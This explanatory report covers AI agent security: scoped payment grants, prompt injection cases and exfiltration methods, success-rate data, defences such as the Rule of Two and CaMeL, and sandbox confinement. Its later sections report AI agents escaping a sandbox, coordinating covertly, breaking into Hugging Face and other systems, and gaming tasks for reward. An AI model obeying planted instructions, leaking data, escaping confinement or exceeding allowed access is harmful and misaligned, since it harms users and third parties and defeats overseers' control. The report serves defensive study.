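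An ordinary OAuth token has only some of these properties. Its holder can use it and can't forge it, but a token for "files:read" may give access to every file in the store. The agent still chooses a file by name, and the name can come from anyone who sends the agent a message.

### A $400 grant and a $150 grant

Suppose that on Monday at 10:00 a user allows a travel agent to spend up to $400 over two days. The agent asks a helper agent to buy train tickets and gives it a narrower grant of $150. A payment service holds the user's card, so neither agent sees the card number. The grants might look like this:

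```
Grant 1   signed by:  user
          holder:     travel agent
          may buy:    travel, up to $400
          expires:    Wednesday 10:00

Grant 2   signed by:  travel agent
          holder:     helper
          parent:     Grant 1
          may buy:    train tickets, up to $150
          expires:    Tuesday 10:00
```

To pay for a ticket, the helper sends both grants and signs the request with its own key. The payment service checks the chain of signatures, in which the user must have signed Grant 1, the travel agent Grant 2, and the helper the request. It then checks that Grant 2 is no broader than Grant 1. For Otsuka and colleagues, the defining rule of delegation is that each step may narrow the authority but never widen it. The service also checks that both grants are still valid and that the payment doesn't exceed what remains of either limit.

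| Request, in order | Result | Left on Grant 1 | Left on Grant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper buys a $90 train ticket | Paid | $310 | $60 |
| Helper tries to buy a $70 train ticket | Refused: over the helper's limit | $310 | $60 |
| Helper tries to buy a $50 flight | Refused: not a train | $310 | $60 |
| Helper changes its limit to $300 and tries again | Refused: the travel agent's signature no longer matches | $310 | $60 |
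| Helper sends Grant 1 alone | Refused: the travel agent hasn't signed the request | $310 | $60 |
| Travel agent books a $280 hotel | Paid | $30 | $60 |
| Helper tries to buy a $40 train ticket | Refused: over the travel agent's limit | $30 | $60 |
| User revokes Grant 1; helper tries to buy a $20 train ticket | Refused: the parent grant is no longer valid | None | None |

The two spending limits work only because a single service keeps count. If each railway checked the grants by itself, the helper could spend $150 at each of three railways, $450 in total. The rule about trains doesn't need a shared count, so any seller could enforce it alone.

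Revoking Grant 1 also disables Grant 2, even if the user never knew the helper existed. Revoking only Grant 2 stops the helper's purchases but lets the travel agent continue. Neither step cancels the train ticket or the hotel. Both programs may also keep running and retain what they have learned about the user. The checks wouldn't have caught a $90 ticket to the wrong city.

### Instructions that don't fit a scope

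People usually give instructions that no scope can express, such as "sort out my trip, but don't do anything silly". Otsuka and colleagues reviewed the main standards and rated OAuth only a partial solution for agents, in part because it doesn't connect scopes to what an agent is able to do.

South and colleagues distinguish limits on tasks, such as "draft a financial report", from limits on resources, such as a folder or database. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably, but task limits are harder to define. They propose having a language model turn the user's words into a list of permitted resources, which the user then checks. In their example, a user lets an agent work in the folders for "projectAlpha" but not in those with financial information. The model writes a rule that permits the project's folders and blocks one called "financials2023".

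That rule could be right when the user approves it but wrong a month later, after a colleague adds a folder called "payroll". South and colleagues recognise this danger. They also recognise that the model may misunderstand the instruction, the user may miss the mistake, and an attacker may trick the model into writing a rule that is too broad. They leave it to future research to find out how reliably models can translate such instructions into rules.

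More detailed rules aren't necessarily safer, because people have to understand them. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) examines OpenClaw's allowlists, which can apply to the whole installation, a single agent, a session or a tool. Complicated rules determine which allowlist takes priority. Users may weaken a protection by mistake, and an audit may miss the mistake because the software is correctly following a rule the user didn't mean to write.

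### Too many requests for approval, or too few

A system can ask the user about anything its rules don't cover. South and colleagues support this for rare or sensitive actions but warn of "prompt fatigue", in which users approve requests without reading them. They cite research on security staff who face too many alerts, which doesn't show how quickly people stop reading an agent's requests.

If an agent asks for approval 60 times during a task and each request takes ten seconds to read, the user spends ten minutes supervising work that was meant to save time. This burden can lead to tools like OpenClaw's Chrome extension, which is appealing partly because nobody has to be present to approve a connection.

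Asking once at the start has the opposite weakness. In an example from WorkOS's *MCP* (2026), an agent tries to delete a company's production database using administrator rights the user granted three hours earlier. The token is valid and the scope is sufficient, but the MCP server has no standard way to check whether the user is still there. WorkOS sells login software and would benefit from demand for more checks, but Dissanayaka also notes that OAuth records consent only once, possibly hundreds of actions before the one that matters.

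IMDA advises letting agents do low-risk work on their own and requiring approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and messages sent on behalf of an organisation. The software around the model should enforce this approval step, because a model can fail to follow an instruction to ask. IMDA also recommends testing what happens when the user says no. An agent told to "clean up the folder" should show what it plans to delete and wait for approval. One request that lists 40 files is easier to judge than 40 separate requests, if the user reads the list.

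### Long delegation chains

OAuth works well when a user grants authority to one agent, but Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several agents. The payment service in the $400 example could check both grants because they followed the same format. A chain that crosses several companies may have no common format or shared record of spending. Reid and colleagues warn more generally that organisations lose control of the agents they deploy as those agents cross into other organisations.

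MCP bans servers from forwarding users' tokens. If a booking server instead uses its own credential to contact a railway, nobody can steal the user's token along the way, but the railway sees only the server's authority, which may cover thousands of customers. Unless the server passes on the $150 limit in some other form, the railway can't enforce it, and the server could become a confused deputy.

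Agents can also pass limits to each other in ordinary language. South and colleagues describe a project agent that asks an accounting agent for financial data. The accounting agent replies with a precise version of the permission, such as read-only access to two columns of a table, and the user or the project agent approves it. This creates a useful record, but each added agent is another chance to mistranslate the limits. If each translation is correct 98% of the time, a chain of five is correct only about 90% of the time.

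Otsuka and colleagues cite figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. Revoking a shared key stops every agent that uses it, just as revoking an operator's shared signature does.

### Slow revocation

Revocation may not take effect immediately. Many servers check an access token's signature and expiry time without contacting the authorization server, so they can keep accepting the token after the user has revoked the grant. FlowHunt's *MCP Authentication and Authorization* warns that a stolen token can keep working until it expires, even after the user logs out or changes the password. At one request per second, a thief could make up to 300 requests with a token that lasts five minutes and 86,400 with one that lasts a day.

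Short-lived tokens suit quick tasks better than long ones. An agent that works for ten hours with five-minute tokens needs about 120 of them, and asking the user to approve each one would be impractical. Refresh tokens let the agent renew its access automatically until the user revokes the grant. The agent then loses access within five minutes of revocation, but its software has to store a refresh token that may last for months.

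Users also have to remember that a grant exists before they can revoke it. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) points out that permissions can remain valid across sessions and that the agent may use them later for something the user didn't expect. A grant that expires automatically after, say, two days protects users who forget to revoke it.

A server can avoid the delay by checking every request with the authorization server, as the payment service did in the $400 example. This slows each request, stops all work if the authorization server fails, and gives that server a record of everything the agent does. These drawbacks are acceptable for a payment or a deletion, which may be impossible to reverse. A five-minute delay does little harm when an agent is only reading a train timetable.

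## What goes wrong when an agent can read anything?

An agent built on a language model receives its user's instructions and the pages it visits as the same kind of text, so a sentence on a page can change what the agent does next. This can happen even when the agent is only reading a train timetable.

The harness joins the developer's rules, the user's request and the page into one sequence of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. The programmer Simon Willison explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that models can't reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. Agents are useful because they follow instructions written in ordinary language, but they may follow those instructions no matter who wrote them.

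Prompt injection exploits this weakness by planting text that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A carelessly written website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, so a visitor who types part of a command can make the database run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from the other text they read.

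Willison distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is usually the victim, from jailbreaking, in which users trick a model into breaking its safety rules.

### From a planted sentence to a leaked file

Suppose the Lisbon traveller asks an agent to compare hotels in Oslo, and the agent can also open a folder containing the traveller's passport details.

1. An attacker adds a sentence to a hotel page in white letters on a white background. It tells booking assistants to register the guest's travel documents to get a lower rate.
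2. The agent opens the page. A person looking at it wouldn't notice the sentence, but the harness sends it to the model along with the prices.
3. The model treats registration as part of the job and opens the passport file.
4. The model asks the harness to open an address on the attacker's site, with the passport number at the end of the address.
5. The attacker's server records the address and returns an ordinary page. The agent recommends a hotel, and its answer looks normal.

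The agent was a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. It never exceeded its permissions, because the traveller had let it read the folder and open web pages.

Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* describes a similar attack that Sasi Levi and Noma Security demonstrated on Salesforce's Agentforce in September 2025. The researchers hid instructions in a form that companies use to collect details from prospective customers. The text included a harmless question about mixing red and yellow, followed by an instruction to list other prospective customers' email addresses and put them in an image's URL. When a Salesforce user asked the agent about the entry, the request for the image sent the email addresses to the researchers' server.

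Salesforce had tried to prevent this by loading images only from approved domains. One of those domains had expired, so the researchers registered it. Salesforce then corrected its list and stopped the agent from generating links to untrusted domains.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, instructions planted in the untrusted content can lead it to send the private data to an attacker. A single email tool can provide all three, since the mailbox is private, strangers can write to it, and the agent can send replies.

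The Model Context Protocol makes the combination easy to create by accident, because it encourages people to connect tools from different companies. One tool may read private files while another opens web pages. Each company can secure its own tool, but Willison argues that none can protect a user who combines tools dangerously.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this observation into advice for developers. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have at most two of three properties in a session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to private data or sensitive systems, and being able to change something or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, for example with a person approving its actions.

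| Untrusted input | Private data | Can send or change things | Example adapted from Meta | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | A travel assistant that can't book without a person's approval | Allowed |
| Yes | No | Yes | A research browser in a sandbox, without the user's logins | Allowed |
| No | Yes | Yes | A coding agent that reads only material from trusted authors | Allowed |
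| Yes | Yes | Yes | An email assistant that reads all mail and replies freely | Only with supervision |

Willison was mainly describing theft, but Meta's third property includes any change the agent can make. So the Rule of Two also covers an injected instruction to delete a company's database.

The allowed combinations are safer, but not completely safe. A hostile page could make the research browser post spam, a risk Meta says the rule doesn't address. Such a page could also cause the travel assistant to recommend a worse hotel.

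The rule is hard to apply to browsing, because even a GET request can send data out, as it did in the hotel example. Meta therefore limits its travel assistant to addresses from trusted sources, so it can't open ones it composed itself. A general-purpose agent in the user's logged-in browser usually has all three properties from the start.

An agent can switch from one allowed combination to another if the switch breaks the chain of attack. For example, it might search the open web first, then lose its outside connection before opening the company's files. Restoring the connection in the same session would be dangerous, since the hostile sentence may still be in the text the model is working with. Starting a new session may not solve the problem. The University of Washington's Security and Privacy Research Lab found that instructions planted in an agent's memory files can also be used to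 attack future sessions.

### How often attacks succeed

Attack success rates have fallen quickly, so older figures are mostly of historical interest. VentureBeat reported on February 2026 tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. With safeguards, the 200-attempt rate was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

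Anthropic published much lower rates in July 2026 in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and safety) for Claude Opus 5. One test came from a competition in which people looked for attacks in 28 scenarios, such as leaking private data or making unwanted payments. The test used 1,130 attacks that tended to work on more than one model. Anthropic built it with the security company Gray Swan, other developers, and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

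Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another developer, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have included such safeguards.

A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 15 would succeed about 38% of the time (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The measured rate for 15 attempts is about half that, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others.

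Anthropic also tested browsing in 129 environments that it had kept out of training. Attackers made ten attempts in each. The strongest safeguards, called auto mode, combine one filter that inspects what the agent reads with another that blocks dangerous actions. The results below are for models using extended thinking, meaning that they reason at length before acting:

| Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Environments breached without safeguards | Successful attempts with auto mode |
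|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

Mythos 5 did badly in this test without safeguards, but fewer than 1% of attacks succeeded against it in Anthropic's coding test. A model that resists attacks in one setting may therefore be vulnerable in another.

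After zero successes in 1,290 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.2%, using the common rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of attempts. That limit may be too low, because the rule assumes independent attempts and each group of ten used the same environment. If 10,000 agents read a hostile page and 0.2% obey it, the attacker controls 20 of them. On the other hand, Anthropic gave its attackers advantages that real ones usually lack, including practice on the test scenarios.

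*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol, a newer OpenAI model, failed about 2.9% of the time against instructions hidden in outside content and 0.01% of the time against direct attacks. OpenAI used a different test, so these figures don't show whether GPT-6 Sol is safer than Opus 5.

Tests by outside companies have produced conflicting results. Willison reports that Trajectory Labs, working for Anthropic, made 720 attack attempts against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests agents on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits if companies stay worried about attacks.

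Browsers normally follow the same-origin policy, which stops one website from reading another's pages. A hotel's page can't read the webmail open in the next tab, but an agent that can see both tabs could copy text from one to the other. In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) studied seven browsers with built-in agents. Four created ways around the policy, according to the University of Washington, and the researchers carried out a working attack on one.

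### Training, filters and human approval

Training a model to ignore injected instructions is the least disruptive defence for users. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that learns by trial and error to find weaknesses in OpenAI's browser agent so that the company can fix them. But ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

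An agent sometimes needs to follow instructions on a page, such as when a user asks it to install a program using the program's online guide. Training therefore can't just teach a model to ignore every instruction on a page. The model has to work out which instructions serve the user's request, and a good attack makes a harmful instruction look like one that does.

Filters also have trouble recognizing malicious instructions that look legitimate. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It looked like a routine message about a company restructuring and said that the recipient's assistant had permission to submit an employee's name and address to an outside system. In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about new employees. To catch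 it, a filter would have to know that the claim of permission was false, which OpenAI compares to detecting a lie without the necessary context.

Filters can still make successful attacks rarer. In Anthropic's coding test, a filter that checked what the agent read reduced the success rate of attacks against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%. But in a test of computer use without extended thinking, the same kind of filter made no measurable difference. Filters can also block legitimate pages and actions, and stricter filters usually make more of these mistakes.

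Human approval takes the user's time and may provide little protection. In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid developers approved or refused a coding agent's actions. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. According to Willison, only 13.6% of developers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of these commands. Anthropic was making auto mode the default for most Claude Code plans at the time, so it had an interest in this result.

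The study casts doubt on the Rule of Two's main fallback, which is to have a person supervise an agent that has all three properties. Users may find OpenAI's approval requests easier to judge than the safety of a long computer command, because the requests show what information the agent is about to send, such as a passport number.

Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but doubts that it can stop every attack. For example, a software package's instructions could include a command for the agent to run a second package that secretly uploads the user's data. The command would look like an ordinary step in testing the software.

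### Tracking where data came from

Another approach is to stop the model that reads untrusted pages from deciding what to do. CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google and their colleagues described in 2025, divides the work between two models. One model sees the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. The other extracts information from untrusted material but can't use any tools. CaMeL also tags data with its source and checks whether that source allows the data to go to the intended recipient, according to Privacy Guides' *Trail of Bits Exposes Vulnerabilities in Agentic Browsers, Compares to Cross-Site Scripting* (2026).

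Suppose the traveller asks an agent to email Ana the hotel address from a booking confirmation. The plan is to open the confirmation, extract the hotel address, and send it to the email address listed for Ana in the contacts. A sentence hidden in the confirmation can't add a step that opens the passport file, because the model reading the confirmation can't change the plan. If the plan took Ana's email address from the confirmation instead, its tag would mark it as coming from an untrusted source. CaMeL could then block the message or ask the traveller to confirm.

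AgentDojo is a suite of 97 tasks, such as managing email, using online banking and booking travel, and 629 security tests. The agent completed 77% of the tasks with CaMeL and 84% without it, so the protection reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth.

CaMeL's drawbacks may be greater for open-ended browsing. An agent can't plan every step of a refund on an unfamiliar website before seeing the site. A request such as "follow the instructions in my landlord's email" is even harder, because the untrusted email contains the plan. Someone also has to write the rules about who may receive which data. CaMeL doesn't make the information reliable either, so a hotel page could still give a false price.

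### Limits on links

Developers can also restrict which addresses an agent may open. This can stop data from leaving after an injection, though it doesn't prevent the injection itself. The simplest version is an allowlist of trusted sites, which attackers have repeatedly found ways around. Some trusted sites redirect visitors elsewhere. Google's coding tool Antigravity allowed a site where anyone can create an address and see the requests sent to it. Anthropic's Cowork allowed connections to Anthropic's own servers, so researchers at PromptArmor made the agent upload files there using an attacker's account key.

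OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a rule that applies to exact addresses instead of whole sites. ChatGPT may open a link automatically only if an independent crawler has already found that address on the public web. The crawler has no access to users' conversations, so the addresses it finds are unlikely to contain users' secrets. ChatGPT could open a hotel's public page automatically, but if the address had a traveller's passport number added to the end, ChatGPT would try another site or warn the user before opening the link.

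The rule will also delay some legitimate requests. A crawler probably won't have recorded the exact address of a fare search for a particular Friday, or a private link to a colleague's document. The user may have to approve these links, which could add to prompt fatigue.

An agent can reveal information through its choice of which pages to open, even when those pages are public. Ayush Paul showed this in July 2026 using a tool that let Claude follow links on pages it had already fetched. Paul built a site with a link for each letter and persuaded Claude to spell out facts about its user by following the links in order. This revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

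Sending a ten-letter name this way takes only ten visits. An attacker might try to get around OpenAI's rule by having a crawler index the letter pages in advance. Limiting how many links an agent can follow on one site would slow the attack, but it would also make the agent worse at ordinary research.

OpenAI offers a stricter option called Lockdown Mode, which became available to personal accounts in June 2026. It limits outgoing requests that could carry private data, which also reduces what ChatGPT can do. OpenAI's head of security said it was meant for people at higher risk because of their work or data. Injected text can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong in this mode. Willison inferred from the mode's existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

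### Combining permitted facts

An agent can also expose private information even without an attacker. Each fact it reads may be available to its user, but together the facts can reveal something that no single source contains.

Suppose a manager asks an agent why a project is late and gives it access to the calendars, expense claims and team chat of a 400-person company. The calendars show that 12 people are unavailable every second Tuesday. Three of them claimed for parking near a hospital on those days, and one of the three asked a colleague in the chat where to buy a wig. The agent tells the manager that the delay is probably due to this employee's cancer treatment.

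The manager was entitled to read all of these records, but the employee had never disclosed an illness. The agent's guess could also be wrong, since the employee might be visiting a relative and buying a wig for a play. Even a wrong guess could affect how the manager treats the employee.

Combining ordinary facts was a privacy problem long before language models. Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code together could identify about 87% of people in the United States. The effort of collecting and comparing records has often protected people. A manager would once have needed a reason for suspicion and an afternoon to investigate, but an agent might connect the same facts in a minute while answering a different question.

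Defences against prompt injection do little here, because the agent is following its user's instructions. Access scopes don't help either if they permit every source. Tracking which sources a conclusion came from could limit who else learns it. If only managers may see expense claims and only team members may see the team's chat, the agent could share a conclusion drawn from both only with managers on that team, but that would still include the manager who asked.

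Models can refuse some requests to build profiles of people. Anthropic tested Claude on 112 harmful computer tasks, including surveillance and unauthorised data collection. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them, up from 81.70% for Opus 4.8. It improved mainly on requests to compile information targeting private individuals and to produce fraudulent documents. But a question about a late project doesn't look malicious, so the model would have to recognise the danger while answering it.

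### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, introduced in 2004, explains why the employee has a complaint even though the manager could read every record. The theory holds that privacy depends on whether information flows as people expect in the setting where they shared it.

The theory describes a flow of information by the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the kind of information, and the terms on which it is shared. Changing any of these can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. A traveller expects an airline to receive their passport number for a booking, but doesn't expect a hotel review site to. The employee submitted a parking claim to get a refund, and the agent used it as evidence of an illness.

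Knowing whether information is public or private is not enough to decide how an agent should use it. A patient's diagnosis is private, but a doctor may properly send it to a specialist. An agent can also create a new danger by combining information that may be public, such as a person's race results and home address, to predict when their house will be empty.

Contextual integrity is hard to implement in software because people disagree about what a setting permits. Few people have settled expectations about what a colleague's agent may infer from their calendar. Some unexpected flows of information are also helpful, such as when an agent notices that medicines from two doctors are dangerous together. Nissenbaum's theory can allow a new flow that serves the setting's purposes better than existing practice, but an agent would still have to judge whether a flow does so.

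Tests suggest that agents have often judged badly what to reveal. PrivacyLens, a 2024 benchmark, tested whether models could act for a user, for example by writing a message, without revealing sensitive information. Even with instructions to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked such information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%, though both models are now old.

CIMemories (Mireshghallah et al., November 2025) tested whether models disclose remembered facts only where they belong. The researchers created fictional users with more than 100 personal details each and gave the models tasks that required only some of those details. For example, a health condition might belong in a message to a doctor but not in one to a landlord.

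The share of details that GPT-5 had disclosed inappropriately rose from 0.1% after one task to 9.6% after 40. Running the same prompts five times raised the share to 25.1%. Models that disclosed less also tended to leave out information the tasks needed. GPT-5 is no longer a current model, but the experiment shows how inappropriate disclosures can add up, even at a low rate per task, when one agent handles all of a person's correspondence.

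Agents could also learn what their users are willing to share. In May 2026, the UW Security and Privacy Research Lab presented a study of what influences people's decisions about an agent's access to data, along with a model that predicts those decisions. Such predictions could let agents ask users for approval much less often. But a user's mailbox also contains other people's information, and predicting what the user would allow doesn't establish that those people consent.

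## Can an agent's network access be confined?

An agent that follows a planted instruction, or oversteps without one, can use only the connections it has. Confinement restricts those connections from outside the model, so the limit doesn't depend on how the model behaves. Confinement relies on a host's control over the programs it runs. That control was the worst problem for the mobile agents of the 1990s, but here it helps whoever runs the agent.

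### What each restriction prevents

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to fix a bug in its payroll program. The company could restrict the agent in several ways, each of which rules out some useful work:

| Restriction | What the agent can still do | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| No network | Edit and test the files it already has | Installing a missing software package, looking up a new error message |
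| Allowlist | Reach a few approved sites | Following a link to an unlisted forum where someone has solved the bug |
| Proxy that makes requests for the agent | Ask another program to fetch something | Anything the proxy's rules don't cover, such as filling in an unfamiliar form |
| Separate machine | Work on copies of the files | Using the developer's own logins, checking the fix on the live payroll system |
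| Short-lived credentials | Log in for an hour, say | Finishing an overnight job when nobody is there to renew access |

A proxy can also log every request for auditing. Some proxies supply saved copies of pages instead of live ones, which works for a programming manual but not for current airfares.

The separate machine is often simulated. Containers, a common type of sandbox, share the kernel (the core of the operating system) of the computer they run on, so a flaw in the kernel may let a program in one container take over the whole computer. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which adds another barrier, but it usually needs more memory and takes longer to start. The extra memory and startup time become substantial for a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once.

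### How a shared service becomes a way out

Few companies cut their agents off completely, because most jobs need something from outside. A common compromise is to give every sandbox access to one internal server that downloads software packages. The sandboxes have no internet connection, but the server does, and only the server's software prevents an agent from using that connection for anything other than downloading packages. A single flaw in that software affects every sandbox.

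A shared server can also connect the sandboxes to each other. If an agent can leave anything on the server that another agent can see, even a file name, the two can exchange messages. Separate credentials for each agent would at least show which one left a message.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's sandboxes had this weakness in 2026. The company was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a known flaw in real software and must turn it into a working attack. The agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of text, called the flag.

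The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install packages through a shared internal service. OpenAI intended them to work alone. It had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the activity that followed came from agents running an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. Other agents ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

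OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it give these dates:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note on the shared service asking other agents for a missing file |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time, an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board |
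| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the agents' activity during an ExploitGym test, but they decide not to stop it |
| July 4–6 | The agents' heavy use makes the service fail; OpenAI discovers that they had taken control of it and rebuilds it |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| July 10 | An agent finds 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed online, and shares them |
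| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent system, without knowing whose |
| July 19–20 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads the company to connect its agents with the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were involved |

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and the agents expected to find material about their tests there. They ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single program on one server to administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. A stolen credential valid for a day would have lasted long enough for all of that.

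The agents also used accounts or applications belonging to customers of two other services and broke into OpenAI's own research systems. There they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI reported no effect on its products or customer data.

Outside investigators estimated how many agents took part. Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the board.

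METR also reported that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers to a test, as press reports had described. Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

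These findings have limits. The investigators focused on July 7 to 13, and there was so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, although METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where noted.

### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI traces the behaviour partly to training. Its models learn by trial and error and are rewarded for completing tasks, and some had earned rewards by going outside the task. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a high reward. OpenAI found in hindsight that agents had increasingly searched for hidden files and tested the limits of their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the research model.

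The agents also had no safe way to give up. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of these may be impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other task ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

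Confinement had made some earlier tasks impossible. On May 8, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it couldn't open without the internet. After a long search for another solution, it tried to reach the internet through the package service and failed. A developer who cuts off the network evidently also has to remove the tasks that need it, or reward the agent for reporting that it is stuck.

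The third cause was missing safeguards. OpenAI's public products instruct the model to stay within its task and use other software to check risky actions, but the test had neither safeguard. OpenAI also wasn't running its monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitor using lessons from this incident. Staff had also received an alert on June 27 and let the test continue.

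Some agents declined to take part. One called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning and added, "We won't." Others objected to particular steps, such as a proposal to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, using systems the agents had broken into. Another agent recognised that Hugging Face had nothing to do with its task and hesitated. When a different agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as permission and continued.

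After the incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model tries to break into surrounding systems while working on ExploitGym. Using the instructions and software harness from OpenAI's public products could reduce the rate more than 100-fold. Because this reduction doesn't come from retraining the model, a developer who tests the model without them loses the benefit. OpenAI ran the test itself and calls the experiments preliminary.

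### What OpenAI changed, and what critics wanted

OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment. It now requires risky code to run in virtual machines with two independent sets of network controls around them, so that if one set fails, the other should still contain the code. High-risk work can't reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a service that supplies saved pages.

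OpenAI also extended its monitoring of written reasoning to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. After a severe alert, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. New training rewards models for stopping when a task is broken and teaches them to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. In late August, the company's largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold.

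Critics mostly complained about how late OpenAI noticed and how little it disclosed. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) asked when OpenAI learned of the escape and argued that anyone watching the test in real time should have been able to stop it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and for $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins said in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the first announcement was more publicity than apology.

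OpenAI's August report answered Bailey's question about timing by revealing that the company didn't know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until about a week after the break-in. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the report still leaves out the prompt the agents received. This omission is serious because OpenAI's own test suggests that a model's instructions and harness can change its behaviour 100-fold. Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell whether anyone had told the agents to stay inside the sandbox.

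### Similar incidents at Anthropic, Meta and a government institute

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. According to Tarre's *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (2026), the review found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. The review covered runs in which Claude could potentially have reached the internet, but many of them may never have offered a real target.

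Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, left the test environment connected to the internet, so these models reached it without breaking out of anything. The models had been told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. A model that believed this could break into a real company while thinking it was doing what its task required.

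The models responded differently to evidence that contradicted their instructions. IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests* reports that an unreleased research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Claude Opus 4.7 also recognised that a system was real but continued, and reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded within an hour. Two of the three organisations hadn't noticed anything until Anthropic told them.

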